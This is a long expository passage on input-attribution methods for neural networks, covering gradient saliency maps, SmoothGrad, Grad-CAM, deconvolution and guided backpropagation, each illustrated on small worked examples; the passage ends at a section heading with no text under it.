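# Input attribution for deep networks: the heuristic origins of its methods and the search for a common theory

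## What an input attribution is and what a theory of it would settle

Input attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It gives each piece of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, a number for how much it contributed to the output. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Most of the well-known methods appeared between 2013 and 2017, from groups with rather different ideas of what it means for a pixel to matter, and they often give different numbers for the same prediction. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows nine methods' heatmaps for the same photograph of a bird side by side, and they plainly differ.

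People wanted such numbers because nobody can tell from a trained network's parameters why it gives a particular output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that diagnoses a condition from a medical image. Doctors who can see which part of the image drove the diagnosis can work out where the model is strong and where they need to compensate for its weaknesses. Developers want the same information for debugging, to catch a model that gets the right answer from the wrong evidence. US lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons for turning down a loan, and attribution methods are one proposed way to find those reasons when an opaque model made the decision (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). All of these uses need the explanation to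 be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computes, whether or not a person would find that plausible; otherwise a doctor, for example, would trust the diagnosis for the wrong reasons.

### Networks, scores and slopes

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In most of the networks relevant here, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. Attribution is applied to the trained network without changing it.

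A network that sorts images into a thousand classes has a thousand outputs, one class score for each, and a last step called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution on the score before softmax. That is a sensible choice, since a probability can go up merely because the scores of rival classes went down. (Not everyone makes it: Sundararajan and colleagues write their definition for an output between 0 and 1.)

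Let x = (x1, …, xN) be the input, and let S(x) be the network's score for the class being explained. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution as a list R = (R1, …, RN) in which Ri is the contribution of feature xi to S(x). When the features are pixels, the list can be arranged in the shape of the image to form an attribution map, a heatmap in which red usually marks pixels that raise the score and blue marks pixels that lower it.

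The difficulty is in defining "contribution", because the definition of an attribution specifies its form but not how to calculate its numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues narrow the definition a little by adding a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of features. They reason that assigning blame for an outcome always involves comparing it with what would have happened without the cause. They suggest a black image as the baseline for images and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the words' numerical codes. Sarpong and Commey list other baselines in use, including the average of the data and a blurred copy of the image. The amount to be explained is then the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. An attribution whose numbers add up to that amount has the property called completeness.

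Many methods start from the gradient, which is the list of the output's slopes with respect to each feature. The slope for xi is how fast the output changes when xi changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass, however many pixels the image has. It works back from the output layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to multiply by the weights and by the slope of each nonlinear function. The slope of a ReLU is 1 where its input is positive and 0 where its input is negative, so the backward signal passes through the active units and stops at the inactive ones.

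Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, sort the methods into three families. Gradient-based methods compute attributions from the slopes. Propagation-based methods pass a score backward from the output, dividing it among the units below by a rule that need not be the derivative. Perturbation-based methods remove or alter features, run the network again and record how the output changes. They are easy to interpret but slow, taking up to hours for a single image, as Ancona and colleagues reported in 2017. These families group methods by how they compute attributions, but methods from different families sometimes provably compute the same thing, and two methods from one family can answer different questions.

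### Two right answers in a linear model

Ancona and colleagues use a model with no hidden layers to show the problem with "contribution". An investor puts $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2. The total capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, which is $115,000.

| Investment | Amount | Slope | Contribution (slope × amount) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 100,000 | 1.05 | 105,000 |
| x2 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

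(The paper prints the last figure as 1,000. That is a slip, since only 10,000 fits the paper's own total.)

Which investment matters more depends on whether we want to invest another dollar or explain the current total. The slopes show that an extra dollar in x2 returns nearly ten times as much as one in x1. But x1 matters more in explaining the 115,000, since its contribution is about ten times as large. Ancona and colleagues call the slopes a local attribution and the contributions a global one, and they think people usually want the global kind from an explanation.

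The contributions also depend on the baseline, which is zero in the table. The baseline could instead be a neighbour who put 100,000 into x1 and nothing into x2. The neighbour ends up with 105,000, and the 10,000 gap between the neighbour and the holder is all due to x2. Against this baseline x1 contributes nothing, although neither the model nor the holder's portfolio has changed.

### The example network

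A linear model is still the easy case, because what one feature does never depends on the value of another. With a few ReLUs it does. Here is a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, small enough to compute by hand:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h3 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
f  = h1 − h2 + 3·h3
```

We call this the example network and treat f as a class score. At the input x = (2, 1), the sums inside the brackets are 2, 1 and −1. The ReLUs keep the 2 and the 1 and set the −1 to 0, so h = (2, 1, 0) and f = 2 − 1 + 3·0 = 1. An attribution has to divide responsibility for this output between x1 and x2. The outputs at three other points also matter because they show what the network does when one or both features are absent, which we represent by setting them to zero.

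| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Starting from (0, 0), switching on x1 alone moves the output from 0 to −1, and switching on x2 alone moves it from 0 to 3. If the two effects added up, f(2, 1) would be 2, but it is 1. The difference of −1 is an interaction, an effect on the output that exists only when both features are present, and it is not obvious which feature it should be assigned to. Assigning it to x1 gives the attribution (−2, 3), assigning it to x2 gives (−1, 2), and splitting it evenly gives (−1.5, 2.5). All three satisfy completeness, but completeness alone doesn't rule out even an unreasonable attribution like (50, −49).

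Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, make the general point that there are infinitely many ways to break one number into n parts, and they complain that earlier work gave no guidance on which way is reasonable. (This is a little harsh on Sundararajan and colleagues, whose axioms exclude most of them.)

### Four tasks for a theory

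Most of the methods began as heuristics, procedures that seemed sensible or gave good-looking pictures, without a derivation from a stated goal. Averaging the gradient over slightly noisy copies of an image, for instance, gives much better maps than the plain gradient does, and Deng and colleagues, writing in 2021, still found the rationale perplexing. A theory of attribution would have to do four things that a heuristic does not:

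1. state what quantity an attribution estimates;
2. derive the methods from that quantity, as exact or approximate ways of computing it;
3. predict when two methods will give different numbers;
4. supply a test that a wrong attribution fails.

Others have drawn up similar lists. The 2021 paper lists three questions: what model behaviour each method reveals, how much of the decision it captures and where it fails. The 2025 survey by Deng and colleagues divides the theoretical literature into work that unifies methods, work that justifies them and work that evaluates them.

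All four tasks are easy for the investment model. The quantity is the change in final capital compared with investing nothing, and it equals slope times amount. Ranking by slope differs from ranking by contribution when the holding with the lower slope is large enough to contribute more. An attribution can be tested by removing the input. Removing x1 lowers the capital by 105,000, exactly its attribution, but the misprinted 1,000 for x2 fails this test. So even though more than one question is legitimate, an attribution can be wrong once someone has fixed the question and the baseline.

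How far this carries over to deep networks is disputed. The 2025 survey argues that if each prediction has exactly one faithful attribution, then methods that disagree cannot all be faithful. Sarpong and Commey would not accept that premise. They argue that every method rests on choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and which reference to compare with, so asking which of two methods is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. The investment example gives them some support. But their position makes the first task more important, because nobody can check a heatmap without first naming the quantity it should match.

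### The missing ground truth

The fourth task is the hardest because there is no ground truth for attributions. Anyone can test an image classifier on labelled photographs, because the labels record what is in them, but no photograph comes with a label for how much each pixel contributed to a particular network's score. Suppose the heatmap for "horse" highlights a corner of the picture and not the horse. The heatmap alone can't show whether the network relies on the corner, which would make the model bad and the map good, or on the horse, which would make the map wrong.

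Sundararajan and colleagues considered the obvious empirical tests of an attribution method and rejected them. One test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score drops, but the score may drop only because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. Another measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person drew around the object, but a network can reasonably use context. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, some of the attribution landed on the leaf. They found no empirical test that could distinguish between the side effects of altering the data, a faulty model and a faulty method, so they turned to axioms. Judging maps by eye is also unreliable. Ancona and colleagues point out that people favour maps that match their own expectations, so an accurate method looks bad when the network relies on features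 people don't expect.

Even a well-known success of input attribution is hard to interpret. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues applied a propagation-based method to a network that told horses from cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than the other. They took this as evidence that the method had exposed a shortcut the network was using. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the watermark doesn't help the network. They made three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog pictures: one with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with it on half of each, and one without it. Networks trained on the first version used the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on test pictures with the same imbalance and 0.79 when the watermark was equally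 common on cats and dogs.

All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous structure in the picture drives the maps, and that earlier successes need to be re-examined. That seems right for anyone who uses a map to find out what a network has learned. It is less clear that the maps are wrong about what the networks compute. The networks trained without watermarks also did somewhat worse on watermarked pictures (0.87 on the evenly marked pictures against 0.90 on clean ones). So the watermark changed their outputs, and a faithful map should assign it some attribution.

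Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish a ground truth about the data, which records the features that really determine the label, from a ground truth about the model, which records the features that influence its prediction, spurious or not. An attribution has to match the ground truth about the model, which they try to establish with artificial data. An existing collection, FunnyBirds, consists of synthetic birds assembled from beaks, wings and other parts, so a researcher can remove a wing cleanly, run the network again, and record the change in output as the wing's true importance. In a real photograph, something has to fill the hole, and the filling brings back the problem of unnatural pictures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the scheme to black-and-white images, tables and time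 series, and they report significant limitations in the nine widely used methods they tried.

This helps only to a point, because results on synthetic birds may not carry over to medical scans. It also defines a part's contribution as the output with the part minus the output without it, which is a contestable definition. On the example network, it would assign the missing −1 to both features at once.

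Meanwhile, the number of tests that need no ground truth has grown. A review that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite counts more than 400 metrics for explanations. Shanklin and colleagues prove that for any two of three common metrics, there is a case in which they rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The first, sufficiency, keeps only the features that an explanation picks out and measures whether the score stays about the same. Comprehensiveness deletes those features and measures whether the score falls. Infidelity perturbs the input and measures how far the change in score differs from what the attributions predict.

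Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite results for the same explanation. A film review might contain both "superb" and "excellent", with either word enough for a network to return a positive verdict. An explanation that picks out only "superb" does well on sufficiency, because that word alone keeps the score up. It does badly on comprehensiveness, because the verdict stays positive when "superb" is removed and "excellent" remains. Both results are correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that choosing between such tests is therefore not a neutral matter of measurement and has to be justified partly by what the explanation is for. They applied this idea to a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons given in its loan refusals, and found that the purpose of the notice justified some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others.

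## Saliency maps and importance as sensitivity

One definition of importance is sensitivity, meaning that a feature matters if a small change in it changes the output. For a neural network, the gradient measures this sensitivity. The first requirement of a theory is to state what an attribution estimates, and sensitivity meets it more easily than most rival definitions do. It is less clear that the gradient is what people want to know when they ask why a network gave a particular output.

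### Choosing inputs for small networks

In the 1990s researchers used slopes mainly to decide which inputs a network could do without. They trained a small network on all the candidate inputs, added up the absolute slopes for each input over many examples, and dropped the inputs with the smallest totals. In 2000, *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods*, by Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa, compared sixteen ways of ranking inputs. Five of them were based on sensitivity and assumed that higher sensitivity meant higher relevance. These five finished in the middle of the paper's ranking. The best and worst methods both fixed an input at a constant value and measured how much worse the network did.

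They also scaled every input to the range from 0 to 1 before training, because a slope depends on the units. If we measure a length in metres instead of centimetres, its slope becomes a hundred times larger, though nothing about the prediction has changed. (Pixels share one scale, so this matters less for images.)

The term "saliency map" was also already in use by then, with another meaning. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, defined the saliency of an input as the rise in training error after removing that input and retraining. Their network used three-dimensional scans of brain activity to predict how often people moved their eyes. Each of the 64 scans had 34,863 usable points, far too many to retrain the network once per point, so they estimated the rise from a Taylor expansion of the error instead. The map highlighted the visual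 cortex, in agreement with other analyses of the same scans. But it was one map for the whole data set, so it could not explain the network's answer for a particular scan.

### From data sets to single predictions

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, criticized the neural-network literature for taking only this "ensemble view". They proposed explaining a single prediction by the gradient at that data point. If p(x) is the model's probability for the positive class, the explanation for the input x0 is the vector of slopes ∇p(x0), with their signs kept. For classifiers that output only a label, they fitted a second model to imitate the first and used its gradient.

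Single cases matter because one overall importance score can hide that a feature works in opposite directions in different cases. In a classic set of flower measurements, petal size was the most useful feature for telling *Iris versicolor* from each of two related species, but in opposite directions, since one has smaller petals than *versicolor* and the other has larger ones.

Their most serious test used 6,512 chemical compounds, some of which cause mutations in DNA. They trained a model on 2,000 of them, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as inputs. Chemists already knew that ten of these substructures promote mutation and that five others counteract it. On the remaining compounds, nine of the ten had positive slopes, and the five had slopes among the most negative, with an average rank of 138 out of 142. An epoxide group usually makes a compound mutagenic, but not if the compound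 is a steroid, and the gradients also recovered this known exception.

The tenth substructure ranked only 81st. Baehrens and colleagues put this down to the training data, which contained too few examples of it for the model to learn its effect. That is plausible, but the ranking alone doesn't show whether the model failed to learn the effect or learned it and the explanation missed it.

### The argument of 2013

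Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to large image classifiers. Their network had learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and they wanted to rank the pixels of a given picture I0 by their influence on the class score. They began with a linear model:

```
S(I) = w·I + b
```

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" starts with a linear class score, S(I) = wᵀI + b, and states that it is easy to see that the size of each weight in w defines the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image I0 it can be approximated by a first-order Taylor expansion, which has the same linear form, with w equal to the gradient of S at I0. The importance of a pixel is then the absolute value of the derivative of S with respect to that pixel.

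The first step involves a choice, because a linear model like the investment example has two reasonable answers, the slope and the slope times the amount. Simonyan and colleagues took the slope and did not discuss the alternative, which others later turned into a method called gradient times input. The Taylor step then limits the answer to how the score would change if the picture changed a little. An attribution that satisfies completeness has to account for the score itself, and in the expansion most of the score may come from the constant b, which belongs to no pixel.

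They also interpreted the largest slopes as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, which accurately describes a gradient. They added that such pixels can be expected to lie on the object, but this is a guess about how networks behave and does not follow from the mathematics.

Getting from the gradient to a picture took four more choices.

The map shows the absolute value of each slope, so a pixel that would raise the score if it were brighter looks the same as one that would lower it. In the iris example, this would erase the difference between the two species. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that whether to keep the sign depends on the images. In handwritten digits the strokes are always white, so the sign is informative. In ordinary photographs, absolute values gave clearer maps, perhaps because an object such as a ball can be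 either darker or lighter than its background.

Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and the score has a slope with respect to each. The saliency map keeps only the largest of the three slopes. It therefore ranks a pixel with slopes (3, 0, 0) above one with slopes (2, 2, 2), although brightening all three colours by the same small amount changes the score twice as much for the second pixel.

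*Class score instead of probability.* Simonyan and colleagues did give a reason for this, but in connection with a different technique, which generates an artificial picture typical of a class. Their worry was the one about the scores of rival classes, and the pictures they got by maximising the probability were indeed poor. For saliency maps the choice matters in another way. If P_c is the softmax probability of class c and S_k the score of class k, then

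```
∂P_c/∂x_i = P_c · ( ∂S_c/∂x_i − Σ_k P_k · ∂S_k/∂x_i )
```

When the network is nearly certain of class c, the sum almost equals the first term, so the slope shrinks towards zero. The slope of the probability, which Baehrens and colleagues used, is therefore smallest for the most confident predictions.

The final map is the average of ten maps from cropped and mirrored versions of the picture. This copies how the network classified pictures, by averaging its scores over the ten versions. The gradient of an average score is the average of the gradients, which would justify averaging the gradients themselves. But the method takes absolute values before averaging, so slopes that cancel in the average score do not cancel in the map.

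None of these choices is foolish. They do mean that the published map is some distance from the quantity in the argument.

### Finding the object

Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to find objects. They entered the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC-2013), in which a program makes five guesses per picture, each consisting of a class and a box around the object. The picture counts as an error if no guess has both the right class and the right box.

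Their program took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as a sample of the object's colours and the lowest 30% as a sample of the background's. A standard segmentation algorithm, GraphCut, then divided the whole picture by colour, and the program drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on pictures with boxes. Their own entry from the year before, also trained on boxes, had an error of 50.0%. This was a good result for a network trained without boxes, and it shows that the gradient carries information about where the object is.

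Success at localisation does not show that the maps are faithful, because the network may be relying on something outside the box, as Sundararajan and colleagues objected. Part of the success is also due to the segmentation step, which has no access to the network. Simonyan and colleagues added it because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, and colour could be used to find the rest. A box around a whole dog therefore counts as correct in the contest even if the network used only the ears.

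### Where the slope is zero

At (2, 1) in the example network, the units h1 and h2 are active and h3 is not. A small increase in x1 raises h1 and h2 equally, and the two effects cancel because h2 enters the output with a minus sign. A small increase in x2 raises h1 and lowers h2, and both changes raise the output. The gradient is therefore (0, 2).

The saliency map therefore gives x1 zero importance, yet setting x1 to zero raises the output from 1 to 3. As x1 falls from 2 to 1 with x2 fixed, the output stays at 1. Below 1, h2 switches off and h3 switches on, and the output rises with a slope of −2 until it reaches 3 at x1 = 0. The gradient at (2, 1) does not reflect this change because it gives only the slope at that point.

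This is saturation: a feature has changed the output, but the output no longer responds to small changes in it. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a single ReLU:

```
f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
```

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, even though x is the only input and the whole output is due to it. Something similar can happen in an image classifier when there is already so much evidence for a class that a little more or less makes no difference.

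Baehrens and colleagues had already seen part of this problem. They described three clusters of points in a row, with the middle cluster belonging to a different class from the other two. The probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of its cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though moving far enough to either side changes the class. They suggested using the second derivatives at such points, which identify the important direction but not which way to move along it. They conceded that this doesn't help where the function is completely flat. It also doesn't help with a ReLU network's class score, which is piecewise linear and so has zero second derivatives wherever they exist.

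The usual response to saturation is to compare the input with a distant baseline rather than with its near neighbours, which means no longer defining importance as sensitivity. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the two best-known repairs that kept the gradient, were designed to fix other defects.

### Noise, and averaging it away

Gradient maps of photographs look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues capped the few largest values, which can otherwise make the rest of the map look black. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three explanations from the literature: the network may really rely on the scattered pixels, the gradient may change abruptly as ReLUs switch on and off, or saturation may give important features small gradients.

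Smilkov and colleagues favoured the explanation that the gradient jumps between nearby inputs. They gradually added random noise to a photograph, keeping it too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every version correctly, yet the gradient values for a single pixel varied widely. The example network's gradient also changes sharply near the point where x1 equals x2. Between (1.1, 1) and (0.9, 1), the output moves only from 1 to 1.2, while the gradient jumps from (0, 2) to (−2, 4).

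If the slope at one point is so unstable, they reasoned, an average over the neighbourhood should mean more. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the picture n times and averages the gradients:

```
SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∇S(x + ε_k),   ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²)
```

Smilkov and colleagues recommended a σ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They chose both settings by looking at the maps. They also compared methods by eye on 200 random pictures, checking whether the highlights fell on the object, and judged SmoothGrad better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients (a method that uses a baseline). They called their explanation for the improvement a conjecture, and allowed that it might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

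A justification of sorts for SmoothGrad came later. It uses a blurred network, whose output at x is the average output of the original network over noisy copies of x. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average, so SmoothGrad approaches the exact gradient of the blurred network as the number of samples grows. Sarpong and Commey state this for the signed version of the method. The result fails if we take absolute values before averaging.

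Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, had concluded the opposite, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expanded SmoothGrad as a Taylor series, got the ordinary gradient plus terms in higher derivatives, and found no term for smoothing. The series looks right, but the conclusion looks wrong. Averaging a function over Gaussian noise and writing the result in terms of its derivatives at the centre gives exactly these extra terms, so the series as a whole represents the smoothing.

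So SmoothGrad does estimate something definite, but what it estimates depends on the noise level:

| Noise level σ | Gradient of the blurred example network at (2, 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) |
| 0.5 | (−0.16, 2.15) |
| 1 | (−0.56, 2.40) |

With more noise, more of the samples land where x1 lowers the output, and x1 gets a negative score. The noise eases saturation a little, but only if it reaches past the flat part. For the single ReLU at x = 2, a σ of 0.5 gives a slope of 0.02. The derivation gives no reason to study the blurred network in order to understand the original one, and no way to choose the amount of blur.

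Seo and colleagues' other result is a stronger argument against judging maps by eye. VarGrad, a method related to SmoothGrad, takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average. They showed that its result does not depend on the ordinary gradient, yet its maps looked about as good as those of other methods. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so VarGrad would give every feature a score of zero, including both holdings in the investment model.

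Researchers have still not settled the matter. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) tries to build a theoretical framework for why adding noise to the input reduces noise in the saliency map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad with about 50 samples and 5 to 20% noise, partly following the 2017 recommendation. It says it is still uncertain whether the grain in these maps reflects real features of the model.

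### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) objected in *Grad-CAM* that the fine-grained maps of the time barely distinguished between classes. In their example, a picture of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) gave nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". They produced a map that separated the classes by stopping the backward pass before it reached the pixels.

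Image classifiers of this kind are convolutional: they slide small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex enough to resemble parts of objects and the grid still keeps their rough position. Write A^k_ij for the value of channel k at position (i, j), and Z for the number of positions. Grad-CAM averages the slopes over each channel to get a weight for it, adds up the weighted channels, and removes the negative values:

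```
α_k  = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij
L_ij = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A^k_ij )
```

The result is a coarse map, 14 by 14 for the networks they used, which they stretched to the size of the picture.

Grad-CAM can be properly derived for one type of network, in which the class score is a weighted sum of each channel's average over positions. Summing over channels first splits the score exactly into one share per position, and the earlier method CAM (class activation mapping) displays these shares. On such a network, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the final ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues presented Grad-CAM as a generalisation of CAM to networks with other kinds of final layers, but the derivation doesn't hold for those networks.

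*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) traces the problem to the averaging of slopes. For example, if a channel has two positions, both with the value 1, and the slopes are 3 and −1, the first position adds 3 to the score and the second subtracts 1. Grad-CAM averages the slopes to 1 and highlights both positions equally, so the map shows evidence for the class at a position that lowers the class's score.

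The justification for the ReLU in the second formula is empirical. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only evidence in favour of the class, and they reported that without the ReLU the maps sometimes highlighted other objects and localised less well. Programmers have since changed the method further while keeping its name. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that some implementations start from the probability instead of the class score, and others average only the positive slopes.

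Grad-CAM did what its inventors wanted. On the ImageNet localisation task, its top-5 error was 46.4%, against 51.5% for gradient maps from the same network. (The 2013 figure was also 46.4%, but this is a coincidence, as the networks and pictures were different.) In a study, 43 online workers could tell which of two objects a guided-backpropagation map was meant to explain in 44% of cases, and in 61% when the map was multiplied by Grad-CAM's.

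Selvaraju and colleagues also recognised that faithfulness needs a separate test. They covered 2,510 pictures one patch at a time and compared the resulting changes in score with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. The comparison supports their conclusion that Grad-CAM was more faithful, but 0.254 is weak agreement with their chosen standard.

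In another experiment, the researchers imperceptibly altered a picture of a cat and a dog so that the network was more than 99.99% certain it showed an airliner. Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still located the animals, and the researchers presented this as robustness. The localisation was robust, but the result is at least puzzling as an account of the network's behaviour, because the prediction had changed completely and the maps gave little sign of it. In the method's defence, the maps explain the class scores for cat and dog, and an alteration could change the prediction mainly by raising the score for airliner.

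They had more convincing evidence from a network trained to tell doctors from nurses. It did well on pictures from the search engine that supplied its training set, but its accuracy on the test pictures was only 82%. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. In the training set, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the set and retrained the network, accuracy on a more balanced test rose to 90%. The retraining supports the explanation because changing the suspected cause reduced the errors. Grad-CAM helped raise the suspicion, but counting the men and women in the training pictures would have done so too.

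## Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and importance as reconstruction

Guided backpropagation, whose maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical in the Grad-CAM experiments, is based on a different idea of importance. When a unit in the network responds strongly to a photograph, we can send its activity back through the layers to the pixels. The important pixels are the ones that excited the unit, and the resulting pattern should resemble a piece of the photograph. This is a sensible way to find out what a unit responds to. People soon also used it to measure how much each pixel contributes to an output, though it is less obvious that it does this.

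### A network run in reverse

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know why convolutional networks worked so well and how to improve them. They used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which applies a trained network's operations in reverse order.

Going forward, a typical layer applies its filters, a ReLU and then often a max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. To examine one unit, Zeiler and Fergus ran a picture through the network and set every other activity in that unit's layer to zero. They then repeated three steps until they reached the pixels:

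1. Unpool. Max-pooling discards the position of the largest value, so the forward pass records it in a "switch". The deconvnet puts each value back at the recorded position.
2. Rectify. A ReLU sets the negative values of the backward signal to zero.
3. Filter. The signal passes through the same filters transposed, which in practice means flipped vertically and horizontally. A weight that carried activity up from a position to a unit now carries it down from the unit to the position.

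They justified the second step on the grounds that activities that have passed a ReLU are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be negative either. This reasoning holds only if the backward signal represents activities. If it represents slopes, a negative value is valid and means that increasing the activity lowers the output.

The third step is a rough inverse, because transposed weights undo the original weights only in special cases, such as a rotation. At the input (2, 1), the hidden activities of the example network are (2, 1, 0). Sending them back through the transposed weights gives (3, 1) rather than (2, 1).

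For each channel, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest responses in a large set of photographs and projected each one down to the pixels. The second layer responded to corners and to edges with particular colours, the fourth to things like dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. The nine patches for one channel in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background.

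Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and its second layer showed artefacts caused by moving the first-layer filters four pixels at a time. They shrank those filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them two pixels at a time. The modified network's top-5 error was 16.5%, compared with 18.1% for their own copy of the original.

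The deconvnet worked well for inspecting and improving networks, but Zeiler and Fergus did not use it to apportion an output among pixels. To find out which parts of a scene a classification depended on, they covered parts of the picture with a grey square.

### One difference from the gradient

In the paper that introduced saliency maps, Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with backpropagation one type of layer at a time. At a convolution, both methods send the signal back through the flipped filters. At a max-pooling step, both send it to the position that held the largest value, which the deconvnet records in a switch. They differ only at the ReLU, where backpropagation blocks the signal if the unit's input was negative on the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks it if the backward signal itself is negative.

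Simonyan and colleagues called this "slightly different", but the difference turned out to have large effects. They concluded that gradients generalise the deconvnet, since gradients also work for units in non-convolutional layers.

### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, the best-known member of this family, in *Striving for Simplicity*, a paper about whether image classifiers need max-pooling. They replaced the pooling with ordinary convolutions that move two pixels at a time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network had an error of 9.08%, against 9.31% for an equally large network with pooling.

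Springenberg and colleagues then wanted to see what the new network had learned, but it had no pooling and therefore no switches. In principle this was an advantage, because without switches the deconvnet needs no input picture and can show what a unit responds to in general. This worked for the first three layers, but for higher layers it produced no recognisable structure. They attributed the failure to invariance, since a unit that responds to many versions of a thing has no single pattern to display. They needed a way to tie the result to a particular picture.

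The forward ReLUs supplied one. Springenberg and colleagues blocked the signal wherever backpropagation would block it and also wherever the deconvnet would. They called the result guided backpropagation, since the signal from above adds guidance to the usual backward pass. If z is the input to a ReLU on the forward pass and R is the signal that reaches it from above on the backward pass, the three rules are:

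```
gradient:                pass R if z > 0,            otherwise 0
deconvolution:           pass R if R > 0,            otherwise 0
guided backpropagation:  pass R if z > 0 and R > 0,  otherwise 0
```

They argued for the extra condition on the grounds that negative signals belong to units that lower the activity they wanted to visualise. Otherwise, they judged the method by looking at the pictures and did not measure whether the pictures were faithful. To give the deconvnet a fair chance, they inserted max-pooling into the finished network so that it had switches. Guided backpropagation looked equally good with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. They conceded that adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they also tried a network trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures.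 They stated that both methods compute an "imputed" version of the gradient rather than the true one.

Guided backpropagation is still used because its heatmaps are sharp. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists relatively high-resolution heatmaps as the main strength of both deconvolution and guided backpropagation, and *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies guided backpropagation to a network that classifies heart recordings.

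### The three rules on the example network

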